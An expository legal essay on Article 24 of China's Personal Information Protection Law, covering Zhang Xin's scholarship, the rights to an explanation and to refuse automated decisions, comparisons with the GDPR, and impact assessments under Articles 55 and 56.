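# Zhang Xin on automated decision-making in China's Personal Information Protection Law

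## Zhang Xin and the text of Article 24

China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) is the country's general data protection statute. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress adopted it on 20 August 2021, and it took effect on 1 November. Article 24 governs automated decision-making, which means using computer programs to assess people from their personal information and make decisions about them, such as what price to show a shopper or whether to lend to an applicant. It requires companies and agencies to decide transparently and fairly, limits personalised marketing, and gives people a right to an explanation and a right to refuse when a decision affects them seriously. Wang Menglu (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China*, describes a wider regime that China built gradually across many areas of law, including separate rules for services that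 recommend content by algorithm.

Zhang Xin (张欣), a legal scholar at the University of International Business and Economics (UIBE) in Beijing, wrote about the explanation of algorithmic decisions before Article 24 existed. In early 2018 she was an assistant professor at UIBE and spent two months as a visitor at the National University of Singapore. Her profile there, NUS's *Xin Zhang*, gives internet law as a main interest, with online public participation, new media regulation and legislation for self-driving vehicles as examples. That list does not include algorithms, but she soon began to write about them. Her study of the right to an explanation, 《算法解释权与算法治理路径研究》, appeared in the sixth issue of the *Peking University Law Journal* (中外法学) for 2019. Her paper on algorithmic impact assessment, a structured review of what an algorithmic system may do to people and who answers for it, followed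 in the second issue of *Studies in Law and Business* (法商研究) for 2021. She was an associate professor by the time Yang and Liu (2024) quoted her on generative AI in *AI revolution*, a China Daily feature. By July 2026 she was vice dean of the UIBE law school and also served the Cyber and Information Law Society, part of the China Law Society, as deputy secretary-general, according to the agenda of the society's *2026 Conference on Global AI Governance* (2026).

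The Singapore profile and the conference agenda give the name only in roman letters. The university, faculty and field all match, so the identification is fairly safe, though the name is common. Zhang Xin is most likely to be confused with Zhang Linghan (张凌寒) of the China University of Political Science and Law, who has also published on the right to an explanation and on the algorithm rules in the draft PIPL. Yang and Liu quote both scholars in the same article. Zhang Xin told them that global AI governance leaned heavily on nonbinding measures, that self-regulation by AI companies was not enough, and that more laws would follow. These remarks express a general preference for binding rules, but Article 24 does not come up in the interview, and the remarks are too general to show Zhang Xin's view of it.

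### What counts as an automated decision

Article 73 defines automated decision-making as the activity of using a computer program to automatically analyse or assess a person's behaviour and habits, interests and hobbies, or financial, health or credit standing and the like, and then making a decision (official text, *中华人民共和国个人信息保护法*, Standing Committee, 全国人民代表大会常务委员会, 2021). *聚光灯下的新篇章* by Duan (段), Cai (蔡) and colleagues (2021), a client note that the law firm Han Kun dated the day after the law's adoption, lists pushing content, marketing, credit review, screening job applicants and appraising staff as typical uses.

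The definition does not require humans to stay out of the process, so a bank that scores applicants by program and leaves the last step to a loan officer is arguably still engaged in automated decision-making. Within Article 24, the word "only" (仅) appears just in the last paragraph, where it narrows the right to refuse. A "decision" can also be minor. Paragraph 2 applies to content that handlers push to people "through automated decision-making", so choosing the next video in a feed counts as a decision, as does refusing a loan.

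Some commentary overlooks the statute's definition of automated decision-making. Wang Xixin, in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison*, writes that Article 24 leaves the term undefined. That is true of Article 24 alone, but the statute defines the term elsewhere. This mistake does not affect Wang's main point, which is that China has no national legal definition of automated *administrative* decisions.

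The duties fall on the "handler" (个人信息处理者), which Article 73 defines as the organisation or individual that independently decides why and how to process personal information. English translations of the term vary. Prighter's *Chapter II (Art. 13*, a commercial translation, uses "personal information processors", which readers used to European terminology will take to mean contractors working on someone else's instructions. Chinese law calls such a contractor the entrusted party. Government bodies can also be handlers, since Article 33 applies the law to state organs, with some special provisions. Article 3 extends the law to handlers abroad if they offer products or services to people in China or analyse and assess their behaviour there. The definition of automated decision-making also uses the verbs "analyse" and "assess", so a foreign company that profiles people in China to make decisions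 about them will usually come within Article 24 as well.

### The three paragraphs

Under paragraph 1, a handler that uses personal information for automated decision-making must ensure that the decision-making is transparent and that the results are fair and just. It also must not set unreasonably different prices or other transaction terms for different individuals. These duties apply without a request and have no threshold of harm, so they are the same for a trivial recommendation as for a refused mortgage.

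The statute has no test for transparency or fairness. The compliance institute of the Southern Finance media group (南方财经全媒体集团合规科技研究院) criticized this early on, in *个人信息保护法企业合规启示报告*, a guide for companies from August 2021. The institute argued that both words are subjective, and that handlers will comply to different degrees if people understand them differently.

The rule on prices more clearly targets a specific practice, known in Chinese as 大数据杀熟, roughly "fleecing regulars with big data". A platform uses its records to identify customers who are loyal or who do not look closely at prices, and charges them more than newcomers. Wen (温) and Zhu (朱) (2025), in *从消费者权到个人信息保护*, regard paragraph 1 as the central clause against this practice. They add that consumers very rarely win such cases in court, and that some sellers have moved to a subtler form, excluding regulars from promotions.

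Legislators seem to have taken the wording from competition law. Article 17 of the Anti-Monopoly Law, as the Southern Finance institute quotes it, forbade firms with a dominant market position to treat trading partners in the same situation differently, without good reason, "in transaction price and other transaction conditions". The PIPL repeats the quoted phrase word for word but drops the requirement of dominance, so the ban applies to a small shop with a pricing algorithm as much as to a giant platform. However, paragraph 1 protects only individuals, while competition law covered any trading partner.

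Much depends on what "unreasonable" means. Duan and colleagues do not read the clause as a ban on all personalised pricing. They think a shop may still give new or inactive customers a discount or subsidy, provided the outcome is not unfair, but they concede that nobody yet knows exactly what is allowed. They point to draft penalties, published shortly before by China's market regulator, for platforms that charge different prices for the same goods on the same terms because of a customer's preferences or buying habits, where neither cost nor a legitimate marketing strategy explains the difference. The draft suggests what might justify a price difference, but it comes from another body working on another set of rules, and courts interpreting the PIPL need not follow it.

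Under paragraph 2, a handler that uses automated decision-making for marketing or pushing information must at the same time offer an option that does not target the person's individual characteristics, or give the person a convenient way to refuse. The handler can choose which. A video app, for example, can run an unpersonalised feed next to the personalised one or provide a switch that turns the recommendations off. As with paragraph 1, the rule applies even if the effect on the person is not serious. Duan and colleagues report that regulators had been enforcing similar demands for more than a year before the law passed. Officials first checked whether an off switch existed and later whether it worked, and the industry ministry added fake "off" buttons to the targets of an enforcement campaign.

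Paragraph 3 contains the two individual rights, which apply when a handler uses automated decision-making to reach a decision that significantly affects a person's rights and interests. The person may require an explanation from the handler and may refuse to let the handler decide by automated means alone. Duan and colleagues call the first an absolute right to know and the second a relative right to refuse, because human involvement removes only the right to refuse. In the bank example, if a loan officer really does weigh the program's score before turning an applicant down, the applicant can demand an explanation but has no right to refuse.

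The law does not define significant impact. Drawing on European experience, Duan and colleagues suggest that it includes discriminatory treatment, the loss of a deal or a job, rewards and penalties, and decisions with legal effect. This is sensible advice to clients, but it has no basis in the Chinese text. It is also somewhat unclear what a person may refuse. Read literally, paragraph 3 lets people object to a *way* of deciding, which might mean that they can object before any decision exists. The law firm interprets it as a right to refuse the decision itself. The paragraph does not specify what the handler must do next, such as start again with a human in charge or drop the matter.

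Article 24 is usually compared with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which generally prohibits fully automated decisions but allows exceptions. Wang Yuan (王苑) (2022) explains in *完全自动化决策拒绝权之正当性及其实现路径* that Chinese law instead gives individuals a right to refuse such decisions.

Article 24 is also in a slightly odd place. Its rights to an explanation and to refuse are in Chapter 2 of the PIPL, among the general rules for handlers, rather than in Chapter 4, which covers individual rights such as access, correction and deletion. This makes it easy to mix up neighbouring provisions. The Southern Finance institute does this when it describes the right to refuse significant decisions as a right to a "convenient" method of refusal. The word "convenient" comes from the marketing rule in paragraph 2. Any right to the same convenience under paragraph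 3 would have to come from Article 50, which requires handlers to set up a convenient mechanism for requests to exercise rights.

### From first draft to final text

The reports that accompanied each version of the bill, printed in the legislature's official gazette, show that Article 24 grew in response to outside pressure. Liu Junchen of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission presented the first draft, which had seventy articles, on 13 October 2020. Liu's speech mentioned automated decision-making only as one item in a list of situations that needed specific rules.

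That draft already contained a right to an explanation. According to the Southern Finance institute, people could ask for one where "the individual believes" (个人认为) that an automated decision has a significant impact on their rights and interests. The second draft, of April 2021, dropped those words. The institute welcomed the change because people differ in how alert they are to algorithms, so a rule that depended on their beliefs would bind handlers weakly. It said the deletion moved the responsibility onto the handler.

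The first draft, however, let people demand an explanation if they believed the impact was significant, whereas the final text requires the impact to be significant in fact, which a handler can dispute. A customer who suspects that an algorithm has done real damage, but needs the explanation to find out, may be worse off than before. Which effect dominates depends on who has to prove significance, and paragraph 3 has no rule on that. The institute's account of the motive is a guess, because the legislature's reports do not explain the change. Jiang Bixin, who presented the second draft in late April 2021, went through seven groups of changes without mentioning this one, so it was presumably among what Jiang called textual edits.

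Jiang mentioned marketing. The April report in the Standing Committee's record gives the rule in almost its final form, with a non-personalised option or a way to refuse. The enacted version adds the word "convenient".

The ban on unreasonable price differences, the only part of Article 24 aimed at a specific commercial practice, was added last and appeared in neither of the drafts the legislature had released for public comment. Public anger over the overcharging of regular customers had been building for some time. Wen and Zhu cite a call in the overseas edition of the *People's Daily* in January 2021 for heavy penalties, and a written pledge by ten platforms, including JD.com and Meituan, not to engage in the practice. On 17 August 2021, Jiang reported that members of the Standing Committee, local governments, ministries and the public had specifically asked for rules on the practice,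 and recommended the new clause. The Standing Committee adopted the law three days later.

Zhang wrote both papers before the vote, when the wording of Article 24 was not yet final, so neither can be a commentary on the article as enacted. The study of the right to an explanation appeared about ten months before Liu presented the first draft, when officials were already working on the bill but had published no text. The impact assessment paper dates from the spring of 2021, when the first draft was public but the price clause did not yet exist. The dates alone do not show that Zhang influenced the result. Liu said in the speech that the drafters had commissioned studies from a group of experts, and Jiang refers repeatedly in the reports to suggestions from "experts", but neither names any scholar.

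## The rights to an explanation and to refuse an automated decision

Zhang Xin's 2019 paper deals with the right to an explanation and, as its title indicates, with ways of governing algorithms more broadly. Later scholars cite it when they write about automated decisions. For example, Chen and Yan (2022) cite page 1425 in *On the Fair Analysis Obligation of Data Processor in Automated Decision-making*. That citation doesn't show what Zhang argued, and the title only weakly suggests that Zhang saw the right as one of several ways to govern algorithms. Neither shows Zhang's views on the right's purpose, its limits, or whether an explanation should cover the whole system or the single decision.

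Zhang has also written on the right not to be bound by automated decisions (免受自动化决策约束权), the usual Chinese name for the right in Article 22 of the GDPR. That does not show whether Zhang thinks Article 24(3) grants this right in full, in part or not at all. Other scholars have answered these questions, but Zhang may not share their views. An Jincheng's *算法透明层次论* (2023) offers the most detailed proposal on what handlers should explain, and cites Zhang only for the later paper on impact assessment.

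### What each right gives a rejected borrower

A hypothetical loan application illustrates the difference between the two rights in Article 24(3). An online lender's model gives an applicant a score of 580. The cut-off is 600, so the system rejects the application without human review.

Under the right to an explanation, the applicant can require the lender to explain the rejection if it significantly affects the applicant's rights and interests. The rejection stands during and after the explanation. Under the right to refuse, which has the same threshold, the applicant can reject the decision because a program alone made it, but this right doesn't require the lender to give reasons. The statutory paragraph prescribes no next step. The natural one is for a loan officer to review the application, but the officer may well reject it too, since neither right entitles the applicant to a loan.

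It usually makes sense for a loan applicant to ask for the explanation first. If it shows that the lender recorded the wrong income, the applicant needs a correction, which Article 46 of the PIPL provides for, and a new score. If the data are right but the model cannot account for an illness that led to two missed payments, review by a person would help more. Wang Yuan similarly holds that people need to use the right to refuse together with their other rights. *商业算法自动化决策的私权构建与实现* (2024), an article on automated decisions in business, treats the rights to know, to an explanation and to refuse as separate rights in a "bundle". The right to know matters in practice because an applicant who thinks a clerk read the file has no reason to invoke Article 24(3).

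### What the lender would have to explain

The lender could describe how its scoring system works in general: which data it uses, how it weighs them and where it sets the cut-off. Or it could explain why this applicant scored 580. Ben Zhaoqing (2024), in *算法解释权*, finds the right in Article 24(3) still vague and identifies three points that need work: who may claim an explanation, when they may claim it, and what it should contain.

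The text favours reading the right as one to an explanation of the individual decision. Paragraph 3 is about a particular decision with a significant impact, and Wang Menglu translates the right as one to have the handler "explain the decision". Article 48 separately lets people ask a handler to explain its rules for processing personal information, whatever the impact on them, so paragraph 3 would add very little if it also covered only general rules.

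An reaches much the same conclusion by asking what people need. Information about the model as a whole mostly serves regulators and auditors, whereas users want to know about their own case. An would therefore let a handler, in principle, cite technical cost as a reason not to explain how the entire system runs. The handler would normally still have to answer four narrower questions: why the person got this result, what the person could change to get a different one, what similar users are like, and whether the person's case is too unusual for the system to judge accurately.

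An has in mind the *counterfactual explanation*, in which the lender changes one input slightly, runs the model again and checks whether the result flips. In the invented case, the lender might find that the applicant would have scored 604 with one missed payment instead of two. An also describes Shapley additive explanation, which scores each input by how much it contributed to the outcome. Neither method requires the lender to publish source code, which most borrowers could not read and which might help others to game the system.

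A counterfactual is useful but limited. The applicant learns what would have changed the result, but not whether missed payments should count so heavily. It can also go out of date. Zhang Runchi and colleagues (2026), in *数字金融场景中人工智能模型可解释性风险的特征与治理研究*, list model updates among the reasons explanations of financial AI fail. An applicant who clears the debt and reapplies six months later may be assessed by a new model, to which the figure of 604 never applied.

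Some Chinese scholars raise a more basic objection. They regard transparency as merely a tool for catching unlawful algorithms and improving bad ones, so if an audit does that better, there seems to be little point in explaining anything to individual borrowers. An replies that understanding a decision is valuable in itself. A borrower who does not know how a bank's system assesses people cannot anticipate its judgment or learn from a refusal, and so loses the chance to adapt. People also want reasons from those who decide about them. An compares this to *The Story of Qiu Ju*, a film whose heroine goes from one authority to the next seeking an explanation.

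How well the reply works depends on the reason for the decision. A borrower can pay off a debt but cannot change their age, so an explanation that cites age as the reason gives no guidance on how to adapt. It might still be the most valuable explanation, since it gives the borrower grounds for a complaint. But it would then serve as evidence, the function An's opponents already accept.

An bases the limits on this right on company law. Under the provision An cites, a company had to answer a shareholder's request to inspect the accounts within fifteen days and give reasons if it refused, and the shareholder could take the dispute to court. An wants the right to an explanation to combine strict procedure and flexible substance in the same way. The borrower would make a specific written request, and the lender would have to reply within a fixed time. The lender could not withhold its identity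 or the algorithm's effects, but it could withhold technical information about the model if it gave a proper reason. This is a sensible compromise, though it lets the lender decide first what to keep secret, and it would need a judicial interpretation or ministry rules to take effect. Article 50 of the PIPL already requires a handler to give reasons when it rejects a request and lets the person sue, but it sets no deadline.

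### The European dispute over explanations

In Europe, scholars argued for years about whether a right to an explanation existed. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. Article 22 contains no right to an explanation. Recital 71 mentions an explanation, but it is part of the preamble, which is not binding by itself.

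Supporters of the right relied instead on Articles 13 to 15, which entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In their view, this amounts to a right to an explanation. A European Parliament document of 2020 seemed to favour the right, but Zheng Yiting (鄭伊廷) (2021), in *試析「一般資料保護規則」下自動化決策的解釋權爭議*, doubted that the right could be derived from the individual articles. Zheng also noted that some algorithms were impossible to explain, and thought it unknown whether explanations would protect people. By contrast, *AI可解釋性的法學意義及其實踐*, a Taiwanese article on explainable AI, treats the right as expressly recognised in the GDPR and identifies the difficulty as the lack of rules on what form an explanation should take.

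The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled this argument in February 2025, in a case where a mobile phone operator had turned a customer away after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that Article 15 entitles the person to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complicated formula does not meet this requirement, but telling the person how different data would have changed the result may. An proposes roughly this kind of explanation for China.

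Article 24(3) states the right to an explanation outright, which avoids the European question of whether the right exists. It also seems to cover more cases, because it is not limited to solely automated decisions, while the European entitlement to information about the logic involved applies mainly to the solely automated decisions covered by Article 22. But China lacks an authoritative account of what the explanation must contain, and European law is now ahead on that point.

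### Refusing the decision

Lawyers have also disagreed about whether Article 22 is a ban that handlers must obey without being asked or a right that individuals have to invoke. Tosoni (2021) addresses this ambiguity in *The right to object to automated individual decisions*, whose title reflects the second reading. The difference is large because most rejected borrowers will never object, and a ban protects them anyway. The Court of Justice adopted the first reading in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, describing the article as a prohibition in principle.

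Wang Yuan shares the first reading and argues that human intervention should be understood as a duty of the handler rather than a right of the individual. Wang reasons that a duty better serves justice in the individual case and makes it clearer who is responsible. The Chinese right to refuse brings in a human indirectly, when someone invokes it. Wang defends this choice because it does not burden handlers excessively or hold back the AI industry unreasonably.

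If the invented lender automatically rejects 10,000 applicants and fifty object, a person has to review only those fifty files. Under a European-style duty with no exception available, the lender would have to involve a person in all 10,000 decisions. The Chinese rule clearly costs the lender less, but it protects only people who know that a program made the decision, know that they can object and think objecting is worth the trouble. These may not be the people who fare worst under the model.

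For people who do object, though, the Chinese right is stronger in one respect, because paragraph 3 has no exceptions for contracts or consent. A European lender may argue that it needs automated decisions to enter into loan contracts, but paragraph 3 gives a Chinese lender no such defence. Nor could the Chinese lender easily rely on a consent box that the applicant ticked at the start.

Wang Yuan describes the right as a form of individual participation that people may use before, during and after the decision, rather than simply a remedy afterwards. On this view, the applicant could ask for a human when submitting the form. That fits the literal wording of paragraph 3, but nobody knows before the model runs whether the applicant will score 580 or 680, so the test of significant impact has to depend on the kind of decision, not its result.

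In *免受自動化決策約束權的理論建構及中國方案*, Mei Ao and Li Zihong place the right in a wider legal context. They contrast the European approach, built around personal data, with an American one that concentrates on unlawful uses of algorithms. In their view, China combines the PIPL with its rules on recommendation algorithms and its E-Commerce Law, but the combination still has gaps.

The stakes are higher when a government body decides, because a person rejected by one lender can try another but can't choose a different tax office. *智能行政中自动化决策拒绝权的证成与适用* (2025), which applies Article 24(3) to public administration, calls the paragraph crude in structure and inflexible. It nevertheless favours a middle course between a ban and a pure individual right, with wider application. In *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应*, Zhang Qingbo (2025) would give people a right to refuse and also restrict what agencies may leave to algorithms,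 which helps people who never complain.

### When a clerk approves the result unread

If the lender adds a clerk who approves the rejection without opening the file, the applicant still has the right to an explanation, but the right to refuse is in doubt. The lender can argue that a human took part, so the decision was not made "only" by automated means.

That argument should fail, because the applicant would have received the same answer without the clerk. If a click were enough, any lender could get around the right by hiring one person to click. Wang Yuan's two reasons for wanting a human in the loop lead to the same conclusion. Approving a decision without reading it does no justice to the individual case, and it supplies a responsible person only in the unhelpful sense that the clerk can be blamed for the model's mistake.

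European regulators' guidance on Article 22 likewise requires oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, not just a token gesture. The *SCHUFA* judgment goes further. In that case, a bank refused a loan after an agency produced a score, and the court held that the score itself was an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Neither the guidance nor the judgment binds a Chinese court, but "solely" in Article 22 and "only" (仅) in the Chinese law pose the same problem.

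The harder cases are those in which the clerk does some review. A clerk might only check that the score is below 600, or might read the whole file but be told always to follow the model. In both cases it seems right to ask whether the clerk could have reached a different result and had enough information to do so. The lender will hold most of the evidence, including how long the file was open, what the clerk could see and how often clerks overrule the model. If its clerks have never reversed a rejection, the lender will struggle to show that they make the decisions.

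### Whether a refused loan is significant

These rights apply only if an automated decision has a "significant impact" on a person's rights and interests. Niu Binbin and Chen Yongbo (2024), in *自动化决策权利对抗体系的完善*, limit the phrase to substantial negative effects on a person's rights and duties. This reading usefully excludes trivial complaints, such as those about the order of videos in a feed. It also excludes decisions in the person's favour, so a borrower who gets a loan could not demand an explanation.

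The limit to "rights and duties" is riskier. Nobody has a legal right to a loan from a particular lender, so a rejection leaves the applicant's rights and duties, strictly speaking, unchanged. Read literally, Niu and Chen's formula could therefore exclude the kind of decision people most often want explained. They probably do not intend this, but the statute is broader than their formula. It refers to rights *and interests* (权益), and access to credit is clearly an interest. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of the decisions it covers.

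Even on the wider reading, not every refusal will qualify. Being refused a mortgage can determine where a family lives, whereas being refused a small instalment plan for headphones probably changes very little. A court would need to know the size of the loan, which the invented case does not give, and would also want to know whether the applicant could borrow elsewhere on similar terms.

Yang Jianxun (2026), in *算法解释权场景化配置的公私法区分与合作*, adds another condition for private dealings. The person claiming an explanation must have a specific legal relationship with the decision-maker as well as suffer a significant impact. For public decisions, Yang extends the right to people whose basic rights suffer indirectly. The private rule sensibly excludes strangers who are merely curious about an algorithm. But unless a loan application itself counts as a legal relationship, the rule would also exclude applicants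 the lender rejected, because they have no loan contract, while covering those it accepted.

### How a court might decide

Liu Binhua and Zhao Chenchen (2024), in *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查*, propose a test for judges. Both work at the Changning District People's Court in Shanghai, Zhao in the division that hears internet cases. They complain that judicial review of explanations lacks settled rules, and want courts to fill the gaps in Article 24(3) by working through four elements:

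1. *Precondition.* The court asks whether the decision has a significant impact, and distinguishes between different kinds of case.
2. *Content.* It examines whether what the handler explained is lawful and reasonable, and how far the duty to explain extends.
3. *Standard.* It decides how thorough the explanation must be in the particular setting.
4. *Liability.* It returns to the ordinary rules of civil liability to settle the consequences.

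For the invented lender, the first element depends on the loan and its importance to the applicant. Suppose the court finds the impact significant, and the lender's only answer was "your overall score did not meet our requirements". This is true of everyone the lender rejects, so it explains nothing about the applicant and should fail on content. An answer that identified the missed payments and what would have brought the score to 600 would do much better. The third element governs how exact the answer must be, and a court could reasonably expect more from a mortgage bank than from a shop offering credit on headphones.

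The fourth element may disappoint the applicant. Article 69 of the PIPL presumes that a handler is at fault for harm unless it proves otherwise, but the applicant still has to show harm, and a bad explanation does not in itself prove that a good one would have led to a loan. Wang Menglu notes that when the loss from a violation of personal rights online is hard to determine, a court may award up to 500,000 yuan depending on the circumstances. An order to explain the decision properly, or to have a person reconsider the file, would often help the applicant more than damages.

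Liu and Zhao's complaint about unsettled rules suggests that such disputes had begun to reach judges by 2024, but it does not show how any of them ended. An mentions a lawyer who sued the shopping platform Pinduoduo to make it disclose the algorithm behind a promotion in which users recruit friends to "cut" a price. The case came before a court of first instance in January 2022, shortly after the PIPL took effect. An cites it as a sign that consumers resent being used to attract other customers, and does not report the outcome or any ruling on Article 24(3). The claim would have been difficult under that paragraph anyway, because the lawyer wanted the algorithm itself, which An would let a company keep secret, and because failing to receive an expected discount is much less likely to count as a significant impact than being refused a loan.

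## Transparency, fair treatment and impact assessment

The rights in Article 24(3) protect only people who invoke them, but the duties in the article's first two paragraphs bind a handler whether or not anyone complains. Articles 55 and 56 also require the handler to assess automated decision-making in advance and to keep a record.

### The assessment under Articles 55 and 56

Article 55 of the PIPL requires a "personal information protection impact assessment" (个人信息保护影响评估) in five situations: using personal information for automated decision-making, handling sensitive information, passing information to others or publishing it, sending it abroad, and any other processing with a significant impact on people. The article sets no threshold for automated decision-making, so a video app must assess its recommendation feed just as a bank must assess its credit scoring. Article 35 of the GDPR is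 narrower, requiring an assessment only where processing is likely to create a high risk.

Suppose a food delivery app plans to let a program decide which customers receive coupons. Article 56 sets out what the company has to examine before the launch:

1. *Purpose and method.* The company asks whether these are lawful, legitimate and necessary. The program may well need a customer's past orders, but it is hard to see why it would need their list of contacts.
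2. *Effects and risks.* The company works out what the program could do to people's rights and interests, and what could go wrong with security. If regular customers will get fewer coupons and end up paying more than newcomers, the company should find out at this step.
3. *Safeguards.* The company checks that its protective measures are lawful, effective and proportionate to the risk. It might cap the gap between customers' prices and review every month what similar customers paid.

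The company must keep the assessment report and a record of the processing for at least three years. The statute doesn't specify when a changed program needs a new assessment. This leaves a gap, because a coupon program may learn from new orders every week and soon behave differently from the version the company assessed. Article 54 partly fills the gap by requiring handlers to audit their compliance regularly.

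In a speech on the first draft, Liu Junchen described the duty as a prior "risk assessment" (风险评估) for high-risk processing. The adopted law calls it an "impact assessment" (影响评估), a term that also appears in the title of Zhang's paper from the spring of 2021. It is unclear whether Zhang influenced the change, since European law had used the term for years and the legislature did not explain the change in its reports.

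### Zhang's case for assessing algorithms

In the abstract of her 2021 paper 《算法影响评估制度的构建机理与中国方案》 (roughly "How algorithmic impact assessment works, and a plan for China"), Zhang argues that algorithms have become a form of social power. She recommends impact assessment because it produces a reasonable degree of transparency, builds trust, and links up with data protection impact assessment. The abstract gives little of the reasoning behind these conclusions, so a fuller account has to draw on other writers.

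An describes the power of those who control algorithms as a hidden ability to allocate social resources. The delivery app has some of this power over coupons, and more over riders if a program also sets their delivery times. Customers and riders have little say in how the programs work, and most could not easily find out.

Zhang had already written about trust in a 2019 article, 《从算法危机到算法信任》 ("From algorithm crisis to algorithm trust"), which Huang (2025) lists among the representative Chinese literature on algorithmic trust. Huang distinguishes three meanings that scholars give the term: a feeling of trust in algorithms, algorithms that deserve trust, and trust in the system that governs them. Huang rejects all three as accounts of the legal nature of algorithmic trust, but the distinction is useful for judging Zhang's claim. If an assessment leads the delivery company to fix its coupon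 program, the program becomes more trustworthy, but customers who never hear of the assessment have no reason to feel differently about the program.

Zhang looks to Canada and the United States for models. Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since April 2019, applies only to government departments, which must answer a questionnaire before they use an automated system. The score puts the system at one of four impact levels, and the higher levels bring stricter duties, such as outside review and a human decision-maker. Departments must publish the results. In the United States, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, which Congress did not pass, would have made large companies assess high-risk systems and consult outside experts where reasonably possible, but would have let them keep the results private.

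Zhang's proposal for China combines internal and external assessment, which makes practical sense. *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), an American law review article, points out that assessment relies on expertise and information that only a project's creators can access, so outsiders need their help. But the creators also want the project to go ahead, so they have a conflict of interest if they assess it alone.

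An cites page 112 of Zhang's paper for the point that different models call for different measures and so for different information. An's examples of measures include accuracy, the size of a model's errors and its resistance to disturbance. If Zhang's point is right, using a single checklist for every algorithm would be a mistake.

### Zhang's proposal and the enacted law

Zhang links the two kinds of assessment in general terms. A closer comparison with Articles 55 and 56 shows some large differences, though Zhang could not have made that comparison before the law was final.

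The first concerns who carries out the impact assessment, which Article 55 assigns to the handler alone. Other articles involve outsiders, mostly at a later stage. If regulators find a serious risk or a security incident, Article 64 lets them require the handler to hire a professional body to audit its compliance. Article 58 requires very large platforms to set up an independent supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders, but gives that body no specific role in assessments. A medium-sized lender could therefore go for years without any external check, which falls well short of the combination Zhang proposed.

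The assessment also has a narrower scope. Article 56 covers the processing of personal information and its effects on individuals, whereas an assessment of an algorithm can cover everyone the system affects. An cites press reports that the delivery platform Meituan's time limits put pressure on its riders and endangered road safety. An assessment under Article 56 should identify the harm to riders, because the program uses their data. It could easily miss the harm to a pedestrian knocked down by a hurried rider, because the platform holds no data on that person.

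The statute covers too much in another respect. Wang Yuxiao, Wu Shaoqing and Zhang Jingyi (2024), in *算法影响评估制度的实践路径分析*, find that algorithmic impact assessments in practice cover too wide a range of systems and use methods that are not transparent enough. Wang Yuxiao and Zhang Jingyi work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. The three propose sorting systems by a preliminary estimate of risk, much as Canada grades systems by impact, and concentrating on complex machine learning. Article 55 has no such grading, so a company that must assess every content feed and coupon offer will probably fill in the same form each time.

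The PIPL does not require a handler to publish its assessment, send it to regulators or show it to the people it concerns. Officials can inspect and copy records under Article 63, but they have to ask for them. Very large platforms must publish regular social responsibility reports on data protection, but Article 58 does not specify that these include assessments. Zhang's "reasonable degree" of transparency presumably does not require full publication, but a report that may stay in a company's files until the three-year retention period ends provides very little transparency.

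The statute is strongest on holding handlers accountable for their algorithms. Under Article 66, regulators can act against a handler for neglecting its duties, including the duty to carry out impact assessments, even if nobody has suffered harm. They can order it to correct the fault, warn it and confiscate unlawful income. If it refuses to correct the fault, it faces a fine of up to one million yuan. In serious cases the limit is 50 million yuan or five per cent of the previous year's turnover, and regulators can also fine the responsible managers personally and temporarily ban them from senior posts. Article 70 allows prosecutors and consumer organisations to sue where a handler has harmed many people. State organs face lighter penalties, since Article 68 provides only for orders to correct and for disciplining the officials responsible.

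An impact assessment can also protect the company that wrote it, because a careful report completed before launch would help rebut the presumption of fault in Article 69. This gives companies a reason to assess risks honestly, but also to produce long reports that only look careful, and a court would have to read a report closely to tell the difference.

### Shen Weiwei's objection

*算法透明原则的迷思* (Shen Weiwei, 2019) argues against the emphasis on transparency. Shen defines transparency narrowly as the disclosure of source code, inputs and outputs, and argues that it is usually neither feasible nor necessary. Shen thinks the law should instead rely mainly on algorithmic accountability (算法问责), meaning arrangements that make an identifiable party answer for what an algorithm does and bear the consequences. By this Shen mostly means accountability after harm has occurred.

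On feasibility, Shen argues that disclosure conflicts with national security, public order and private rights such as privacy and trade secrets. If an airport published the program that selects passengers for extra checks, terrorists could work out how to avoid selection. Google once published the criteria behind PageRank, its system for ranking search results, but became more secretive after low-quality and fraudulent sites used them to climb the rankings. Shen accepts that disclosure can work in some cases, such as voting machines, where knowing the code does not help a voter change the count.

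The argument that transparency is unnecessary is stronger. Lay people cannot read code, and experts often cannot predict what a complex system will do. A program that keeps learning may have changed by the time anyone studies the disclosed version. Companies can also hide the important facts among masses of irrelevant material. Shen's best example is Heartbleed, a serious security flaw that went unnoticed for two years in a program whose code was open to everyone. Even a passenger who knows the airport's rule cannot tell whether an officer followed it or acted on a whim.

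Shen therefore wants lawyers to look at how people use a technology and what results from that use. American courts did this with file-sharing software. They first looked at whether a service ran on a central server, but by the *Grokster* case of 2005 they were looking at whether the company was responsible for its users' copyright infringement.

Zhang's abstract does not name Shen, but it contains the beginnings of a reply. A "reasonable" degree of transparency requires much less than publishing code. An internal assessment with some outside review need not reveal anything to terrorists or spammers. Shen accepts that showing sensitive material only to qualified, authorised people eases the conflict, but denies that this removes it. The feasibility objection therefore has little force against impact assessment, or against Article 24(1), which requires decisions to be transparent and does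 not mention source code.

Shen's doubts about prediction do count against assessment, because the delivery company cannot foresee every way its coupon program will interact with customers, rivals and later updates. But holding the company accountable after a harm requires evidence, much of which has to be recorded before the harm occurs. The record that Article 55 requires could show which rule the company actually applied to a customer. Shen approvingly quotes the principles of the Association for Computing Machinery, a body of computer scientists. One of them is that organisations should document their models, data and decisions so that others can audit them. Shen counts this as regulation after the fact, but in practice organisations have to start documenting on the first day.

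An responds to Shen by name. One reply is that people value understanding a decision for its own sake, but this applies mostly to individual explanations. Another is that whoever controls an algorithm will behave better if they expect to be watched, even where a lawsuit would fail. An again cites Meituan as evidence. It would have been hard to hold the company legally liable for its delivery times, yet after the press coverage it disclosed how the algorithm worked and improved it, to protect its image. The case is good evidence that publicity can change a company's behavior, but that publicity came from journalists. It gives less support to a legal duty that lets the company keep its own assessment private.

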